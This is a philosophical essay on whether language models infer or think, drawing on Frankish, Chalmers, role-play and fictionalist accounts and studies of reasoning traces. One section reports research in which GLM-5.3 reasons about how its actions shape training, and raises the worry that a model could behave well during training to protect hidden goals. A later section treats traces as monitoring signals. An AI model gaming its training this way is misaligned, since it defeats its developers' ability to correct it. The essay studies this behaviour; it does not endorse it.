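Frankish grants models many beliefs but only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to give a reply that is cooperative by human standards, which means informative, truthful, relevant and clear. People tell each other things because they have needs that depend on other people. A model has no such needs, so Frankish sees no reason to think it wants to inform or advise anyone. He calls models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means to do with wanting. He allows them only one kind of intentional action, making a move in the game.

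On this account, a model writes "So the change is £2" because it wants to make a good move and believes that this is one. It believes this partly because it believes that the change is £2. The model therefore has a belief about Ana's money, even though nobody is telling her anything. Frankish considers whether the belief might really be about sentences. He suspects that both descriptions pick out the same pattern in the model's replies, in which case it matters little which one we use.

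Frankish grants people more desires than chatbots because people's talk belongs to a much larger pattern of behaviour. Chatbots in 2024 mostly produced text. Models now also edit files, run programs and work on one task for hours, so by his standard they may have further aims, such as finishing the task.

Chalmers avoids the dispute about real beliefs by defining a weaker notion, the quasi-belief. In a passage that Congdon quotes, he says that a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing the corresponding belief. Dennett offers a similar condition as a theory of what belief is, but Chalmers offers it only as a definition of a new term. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon thinks the definition is too permissive, since ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s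 that turned people's statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them.

The same definition would give us quasi-inferring. Nearly everyone, including Lowe, could agree that the thread about Ana quasi-infers her change, though Lowe would add that it does not really infer it. People with different views can use the term to discuss what a model will do, but it can't settle the subject claim. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which Keeling and Street wrote with two other philosophers, goes further and argues that ordinary talk of a model's knowledge, beliefs and desires is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that the model has them, provided that these states require nothing as demanding as consciousness. Whether that argument covers inferring depends on whether Lowe is right that reasoning requires consciousness.

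### Role play

Murray Shanahan's "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022) warned that words like "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), which he wrote with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, proposed that a chatbot plays a character. People can then describe what the character believes without attributing the belief to the model.

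In one of their examples, a chatbot plays twenty questions. It says it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions, and names an object that fits all its answers when the user gives up. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. The character claimed to have an object in mind, but the model had never chosen one.

Ana's sum is different because the premises are on the page and only £2 fits them. A reasoning model could also choose an object at the start of the game by writing its name in the trace. The game therefore casts more doubt on lines that report something hidden in the speaker's mind than on working that anyone can see.

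### Make-believe

The position closest to the no-reasoner view is fictionalism. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) holds that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless and that people who talk to it are playing make-believe. In the 1970s Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, described how his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He thought the program could produce delusions in normal people. Mallory replies that the secretary had watched Weizenbaum work on ELIZA for months and knew what it was, so she was more likely imagining a listener than believing in one.

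Mallory builds on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which real objects serve as props. If children agree that every tree stump is a bear, a stump nobody has noticed is also a bear in the game, so the players can be wrong about what is true in it. Similarly, once readers treat a chatbot's output as English, it is true in the game that the speaker says Ana's change is £2, and a reader who takes it to say £3 is mistaken. This gives Mallory's account an advantage over Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, in which readers could only choose more or less useful pretences.

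People can also learn about the real world from games like this. If you imagine Italy as a boot, you can learn that the town of Crotone is on the arch. In the same way, someone can learn from a speaker who exists only in the game what Ana is owed.

If Mallory is right, the person who seems to say "so" is a fiction. But Mallory separates the meaning of the output from the content of the network's internal states. In the same way, a parrot's brain can represent things even though its speech means nothing. A fictionalist can therefore accept that something in the network infers the change and still hold that the helpful assistant who announces it is make-believe. Mallory limits the theory to the chatbots of the time and allows that later systems might really speak.

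### Characters with minds

Keeling and Street use Dennett's test to argue that some of these characters plausibly have minds, but they don't claim that characters are conscious. They think a character emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model predict each other, rather than existing inside the model.

They begin with characters that don't count as having minds of their own. In a game of Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict what happens by thinking about what the Queen wants. But he can predict it at least as well by thinking about what Roberta wants and how she sees the Queen, and this also works when Roberta steps out of character. The two players' minds are enough to explain everything that four minds would, so there's no need to suppose that the Queen has one too.

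A chatbot's character could fail in the same way if either the user or the model were doing all the imagining. In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck is stranded on an island and befriends a volleyball he names Wilson. Keeling and Street point out that if Chuck's brother joined him, the two men would have no way to check their separate ideas of what Wilson thinks. But two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can ask it, so the character isn't only in the user's mind.

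They also argue that the model is not an actor like Roberta. They cite work by Marks and colleagues (2026) which suggests that, outside user-assistant conversations, a finished model behaves much as it did before its later training and produces text that beliefs and desires don't usefully explain. They conclude that the best predictions involve two minds, the user's and the character's.

The argument is weakest in its treatment of the model. They describe the model as keeping a psychological picture of the user, then deny that it has a mind. If it can keep such a picture without a mind, it might also work out Ana's change without one, and it is unclear why the inference should belong to the character. If it can't, the model looks more like Roberta.

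Ana's sum also gives little reason to think that a character has a mind. We can predict the £2 without any psychology by assuming the sum will be done correctly, as we can with the till. Keeling and Street similarly concede that if a model's only instruction is "You are a pirate", its design and that instruction are enough to predict the pirate talk. A character becomes more plausible over a long conversation, for instance if a user tells it off for being condescending and this affects how it behaves later. A prompt that abruptly changes its attitudes may replace it with a different character, leaving no one accountable for what the first one said.

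### A trace about its own training

Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe a kind of reasoning that tests all these positions. They work at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. While reading transcripts of standard tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. They had not tried to elicit this, and it happened in tests that didn't mention training. In simplified form, one such line of thought is:

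- If I take this improper action, training may reinforce it.
- If training reinforces it, similar actions will become more likely later.
- So I should not take it.

Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. They worry that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training so that its goals survive, and pursue them afterwards. In the cases they found, GLM-5.3 seemed to think the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit developed during reinforcement learning from reasoning about how tests work and how to earn rewards.

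It is hard to say who the "I" in such a trace would be. The weights have the most to gain or lose, because training changes them, but they don't contain the premise about this particular action. The thread contains the premises but will end before any later model exists. It could still be the reasoner, since people also plan for what will happen after they die. Only a system that included the whole training process would both write the reasoning and undergo the change that the reasoning predicts, and the developers who run the training would then be part of the reasoner.

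For Chalmers, the thread quasi-believes that training may reinforce its action and quasi-desires that later models behave well. Keeling and Street could say that the character really has this belief and desire, as long as they help predict what it does. A concern that appears in one trace and affects nothing else would be closer to pirate talk.

Frankish would try to explain the same lines by the model's desire to play the chat game. That explanation is awkward because a remark about training is not an obviously cooperative reply to a prompt that never mentions training. He could answer that past rewards have made such remarks part of how the model plays. But if a concern for later models predicted GLM-5.3's choices across many different tests, his own principles would favour attributing that concern to the model.

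On the role-play account, GLM-5.3 plays an AI that worries about its training, a familiar character in science fiction and safety research. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds warned that a system playing a character who wants to survive could do as much harm as a person who really wants to. On Mallory's theory, it is true only within a game that anyone is thinking about the future, although researchers could still use the game to learn what the system is likely to do. Searle would say that the system manipulates the word "training" without understanding it.

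These descriptions agree about almost everything researchers could observe. A researcher could test whether the lines about training matter by deleting them and seeing whether the model then takes the improper action. If it did, the reasoning would have affected its behaviour, and Højmark and Newman would have good reason to worry. But the result wouldn't show whether the reasoner was the thread, the character or the whole system, because the deletion would change what all three do.

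### Five candidates and no winner

| Candidate | Lasts from premise to conclusion | Brings the premises together | Can be held to what was said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Yes | No | Only in that engineers can retrain them |
| One running copy | Usually, in a short trace | Yes, at each token | No |
| Conversation thread | Yes | Yes, through the text | Until the conversation ends |
| Character | Yes, unless a prompt replaces it | Only if it has beliefs | Until it is replaced or the conversation ends |
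| Whole system with tools | Yes | Yes | Only through the people responsible for it |

Not knowing which candidate is the reasoner doesn't show that there is no reasoner, though a defender of the subject claim might take it as evidence of that. A detective who can't choose between five suspects for a burglary can't conclude that nobody did it, unless all five have alibis and there are no other suspects. Having five suspects doesn't show that there was a burglary, either. In Ana's case, the evidence for an inference has to come from how the cost and the payment produced the £2.

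The same puzzle arises for people. Philosophers disagree about whether a pupil's brain, the whole living animal, or a person distinct from both does the thinking when she works out the change from a purchase. Eric Olson and others call this the problem of too many thinkers. Few philosophers conclude that she didn't work out the change. The question of which one did the thinking may have no definite answer, or several acceptable ones.

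The pupil's brain, body and person normally go everywhere together, however, so a teacher who corrects one corrects them all. A model's candidates don't correspond one to one. One set of weights serves thousands of threads, and one thread can run on several machines and present several characters. This makes little difference on Buckner's account of inference, where the test is whether the system recognised Ana's problem as relevantly like earlier ones. If it did, the thread and the whole system are both reasonable answers to what inferred the £2, and uncertainty about which to choose doesn't support the answer "nobody".

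On Boghossian's account, none of the candidates seems to have the control he requires. The subject claim then rests on that lack of control, and it would be just as strong if there were only one candidate.

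## Is it a mistake to say that a model thinks?

People say that a model "thinks" without deciding whether they mean the thread, the character or the whole system. Someone who objects may mean that nobody has yet justified using the word, or that no thinking takes place. The first objection is a reason to speak carefully, but only the second would support the view that there is no reasoner.

### A main loop called UNDERSTAND

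The best-known warning about such words came in 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs had. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted by Quanta Magazine, he says that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". He says the researcher should call it "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

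Renaming the loop G0034 doesn't change what it does, so if it implemented some part of understanding before, it still does. McDermott's advice is about who has to provide the proof, and it gives no reason to expect that the proof will fail.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell applies the warning to tests. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, so a program that beats people on one set of questions can lead to the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

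"Thinking" began as a label of this kind in DeepSeek's training. The R1-Zero template in *DeepSeek-R1* instructed the model to put its trace between markers labelled "think" and described an assistant that first thinks "in the mind". McDermott's loop would have run the same way under any name, but a language model processes the word "think" as part of its instructions, so the label may make its text sound more like thought.

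### Four charges

Kambhampati and colleagues say that calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking" is wishful, has little concrete evidence to support it, gives people false confidence, and may lead researchers into fruitless work.

All four charges could be true of a system that does infer. Suppose a pupil works out Ana's change in her head and hands in a page of doodles. Calling the doodles her thinking would be wishful and unsupported by the evidence. Anyone who trusted them would be misled, and anyone who studied them to learn about subtraction would be wasting their time. She would still have inferred the £2, and Kambhampati and colleagues don't deny this. They object to the assumption that a trace makes sense to its readers, and they exempt research into how the tokens help the model from their criticism.

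Besides the maze experiments, their evidence includes a study of how clear people find reasoning traces. Smaller models were most accurate when trained on R1's long traces, but people rated those traces lowest for clarity. The traces people found easiest to follow didn't produce comparable accuracy. This is a good reason not to treat a trace as an explanation written for the user. It is weaker evidence against treating a trace as the model's rough work, since a mathematician's private notes can be useful to her even if nobody else can follow them.

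They cite DeepSeek's efforts to make traces readable as an example of misdirected research. DeepSeek explains that R1-Zero tended to use "we" or avoid the first person, but users found first-person thinking more engaging. DeepSeek therefore had people rewrite some traces in a conversational style, then had a model rewrite more in the same way. The finished R1 uses "I" more often. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style "may elicit unwarranted trust" and says that the vivid patterns mostly reflect its own engineering.

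The "I" in R1's traces is therefore partly an editorial decision, which makes it poor evidence that a thinker wrote them. It isn't evidence against a thinker either, because R1-Zero had already learned to solve most of its competition problems before anyone gave its successor, R1, a more personal voice.

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026), Ibrahim and Cheng make a milder version of the charge about research. They accept that human-like terms are often useful, but identify five assumptions behind them that may hold the field back, including the assumption that models must reason in natural language. Kambhampati and colleagues also want researchers to feel free to train models whose intermediate steps are vectors that match no word. This might improve accuracy, but it would remove text that people can monitor, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly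 on how useful that text is as a warning.

### Counting "wait"

Besides the striking line of text known as the "aha moment", DeepSeek's researchers reported a count of ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The researchers took this as a distinct change in how the model reasoned.

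Part of the rise may be due to the growing length of R1-Zero's traces, since longer texts contain more of most words. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and the traces promptly became even longer. The counts alone aren't enough to tell whether the model had developed a new habit of reflection or just had more room to write.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, replaced the impression of an insight with a definition. For an "aha moment" on a given problem, earlier versions of the model must have failed at it and must rarely have changed strategy partway through. In the current version, traces with a change of strategy must succeed more often than traces in general:

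$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shift}) - P(\text{correct}) > \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest improvement that counts. The researchers trained models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights and had another model look for changes of strategy in more than a million traces from mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. These changes occurred in about 6.3% of traces, didn't become more common with training, and were usually associated with lower accuracy. Moments that met the full definition were extremely rare.

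The lower accuracy doesn't show that changing strategy did harm, because difficult problems may lead to both more changes of strategy and more wrong answers. The models were also much weaker than R1-Zero, and the smallest solved almost none of the sliding-block puzzles even after training.

In a further experiment, when a model had been unsure of its first answer, the researchers added "Wait, we need to reconsider" and had it try again. This improved accuracy on the mathematics problems by 8.4 percentage points, though some of the gain may have come from the extra attempt and not from the wording. Still, inserting such a word may be useful even if the model's own use of it is a poor sign of insight.

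### Length as effort

DeepSeek calls the length of a trace "thinking time" and presents its growth as a sign that R1-Zero was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the training method itself can favour length, because it spreads the reward for an answer evenly over the tokens. Suppose a wrong attempt at Ana's problem has an advantage of −0.6:

$$\frac{-0.6}{100} = -0.006, \qquad \frac{-0.6}{1000} = -0.0006$$

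The penalty for a failed attempt is divided among its tokens, so each token in a hundred-token attempt gets ten times the penalty it would get in a thousand-token attempt. Training therefore discourages long failures less strongly, whatever they contain. But the same division favours short attempts among the right answers, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A better argument for the comparison with effort comes from people's response times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites earlier work on seven kinds of reasoning task, in which traces tended to be longer on problems that took people longer. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, so a straight-line relationship accounts for about 12% to 79% of the variation (the correlation squared). The researchers say they aren't trying to show that people and models use similar internal processes.

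Long questions could produce such a correlation without any similarity in reasoning, since they take people longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) removed the effect of question length and still found a clear relationship for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. On a set of visual puzzles, however, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30, and people and models differed in whether their longer attempts tended to succeed. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match when the tasks involved made-up words.

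Some models also have a setting called "effort". According to *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), in two OpenAI models this setting limits the length of the reasoning trace but doesn't control how much the model writes from moment to moment. Changing it made almost no difference to how well trace length matched people's response times, which suggests that the match comes from training. "Effort" is a misleading name for such a limit, but whatever the setting is called, trace length helps to predict which problems people will find hard on some tasks.

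### What readers do with a trace

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the charge of false confidence directly. They recruited high-school graduates who knew some science but would struggle with India's engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems from the exam were correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

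One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, or arguments on both sides. The table shows how often people accepted the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong (%) |
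|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, and people who saw a summary accepted slightly fewer, while acceptance of right answers increased. The study's measure of "false trust" was highest for people who saw no explanation. These figures don't support the study's conclusion, repeated in the group's position paper, that traces and summaries make people readier to accept wrong answers.

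Even these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate is based on about a hundred judgements, so chance alone could easily move it by five points, and the main results come without significance tests. The researchers also made half the answers wrong on purpose, a much higher error rate than people would meet in many everyday uses.

One detail does support their worry. People who found a trace helpful accepted 87% of the answers that came with it, although 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which planted errors in models' explanations, supports the worry better. It found that readers' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed.

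Palod and colleagues varied the text that people saw, not its label, so neither result is really about the word "thinking". To test the objection to the word, researchers would have to show everyone the same trace, labelled "thinking" for some readers and "intermediate tokens" for others.

### The opposite mistake

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers who are wary of treating models as human often make another mistake, which is to judge them by human standards without showing that those standards apply.

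One form of this bias is to treat every failure as a lack of ability. A pupil who can't do a sum in her head may do it easily with pen and paper. In one comparison, people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations without writing anything. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions its top answer was "jars", and after more it was "glow sticks", which was correct. If this model can be said to think for longer, thinking for longer can't just mean writing more.

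They call the other form of the bias "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike ours can't be real competence, however well it works. They wouldn't count a table of memorised sums, like Block's machine, as competence, but they would count a general method of adding, even if no person has ever used it. If they are right, the strange pair of pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59 is no reason to deny that it can add.

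Their remedy is empiricism, which the philosopher Elliott Sober called "the only prophylactic we need". They suggest that researchers start from human abilities, look for something similar in models, and revise their categories until these predict and explain as much as possible. On this approach, a mental word such as "thinks" is justified if it helps us predict what a model does.

Dennett applies much the same test to beliefs. Suppose a model gives Ana £3 in change, charges £14 for twice as many pens and objects to a bill for £8. We can predict all three responses from the statement "it thinks the pens cost £7", but none of them from the plainer statement that the token "7" occurs in the text. The belief may still be only a quasi-belief.

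Millière and Rathkopf have a good answer to anyone who says that a model can't reason because its methods look odd. By competence they mean a computational capacity to meet some standard, such as giving correct sums. They reject definitions that mention biological hardware, since these would rule out computers without examining them. Their answer is weaker against Boghossian or Lowe, because consciousness and control over one's conclusions are not hardware, and a test of competence may reveal neither.

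### Is "intermediate tokens" neutral?

The term "reasoning trace" suggests that some reasoning left the text behind. "Intermediate tokens" avoids this suggestion and describes only the text's position, between the prompt and the answer. The term is useful in experiments because researchers can agree on which tokens they mean while disagreeing about what the tokens do.

Calling a model's written reasoning "tokens" directs attention to one level of description. A pupil's working can accurately be described as intermediate pencil marks, but that description leaves out whether "£8" records the cost of the pens. Someone who concludes that the model isn't writing steps in an inference because "these are only tokens" is assuming that nothing can be both a token and a step.

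Even careful critics find it hard to describe these systems without borrowing words from human life. Kambhampati and colleagues offer "derivational trace" as another neutral term, but it is less neutral than "intermediate tokens", the term in their title. A derivation is a route by which a conclusion follows from premises, and they doubt that traces provide one. They also describe R1 as babbling and call a model's requests to outside tools "commitments", a word that Brandom applies to speakers. Kambhampati and colleagues use it to mean that these requests may have effects in the outside world that the model can't undo.

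The Quanta Magazine essay compares "reasoning" to "horsepower", which nobody takes to mean that a car contains horses. But engineers can define horsepower exactly and measure it, while "thinking" and "reasoning" have no agreed definitions, as the blog post *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces* points out. A writer can reduce the problem by saying what the word means in each case, for example that the model wrote 500 tokens before answering, or that changing the £8 changed the answer.

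### Warnings, blame and checking

For someone who monitors a model, a trace can be useful without being a thought. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs. Its trace mentions a plan to misbehave in 50 of those runs and in 50 of the other 9,900:

$$P(\text{misbehaves} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{50}{100} = 50\%, \qquad P(\text{misbehaves} \mid \text{no warning}) = \frac{50}{9900} \approx 0.5\%$$

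A warning in the trace raises the risk from 1% to 50%, so it would be foolish to ignore it just because nobody is thinking. A trace without a warning is much less informative, because half of the bad runs contain none. Kambhampati and colleagues consider it unwise to rely on traces for safety until there is more than circumstantial evidence that they correspond to what the network computes. This is a good reason not to rely on traces alone. Warnings can still be useful if they only correlate with bad runs, but without knowing the cause of the correlation, nobody can be sure that it will hold after the next round of training.

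The choice of words can also obscure who is to blame. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly tells Ana that her change is £3 and gives her a bad argument for it. "The model thought so" may explain the mistake, but Ana can't hold the model to account. "It was only text" is no better as an excuse, because the shop chose to use the chatbot and the company that built it chose how confident and personal it would sound. They can answer for those choices, correct the mistake and pay for any harm, and they would owe Ana this whether the model had inferred the £3 or copied it. So the need for an accountable person doesn't show that the model didn't reason, unless one follows Boghossian in making responsibility part of what inferring is.

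Kambhampati and colleagues recommend basing trust in an answer on checking it, not on how human its trace sounds. Mitchell gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which people find useful although nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it relies on. When the answer is itself an argument, as in a proof, checking it means checking every step, but that doesn't require a view about what happened inside the model. Ana can check her £2 in a few seconds, but if she asks for legal advice, she may need a lawyer to check it, however thoughtful the trace appears.
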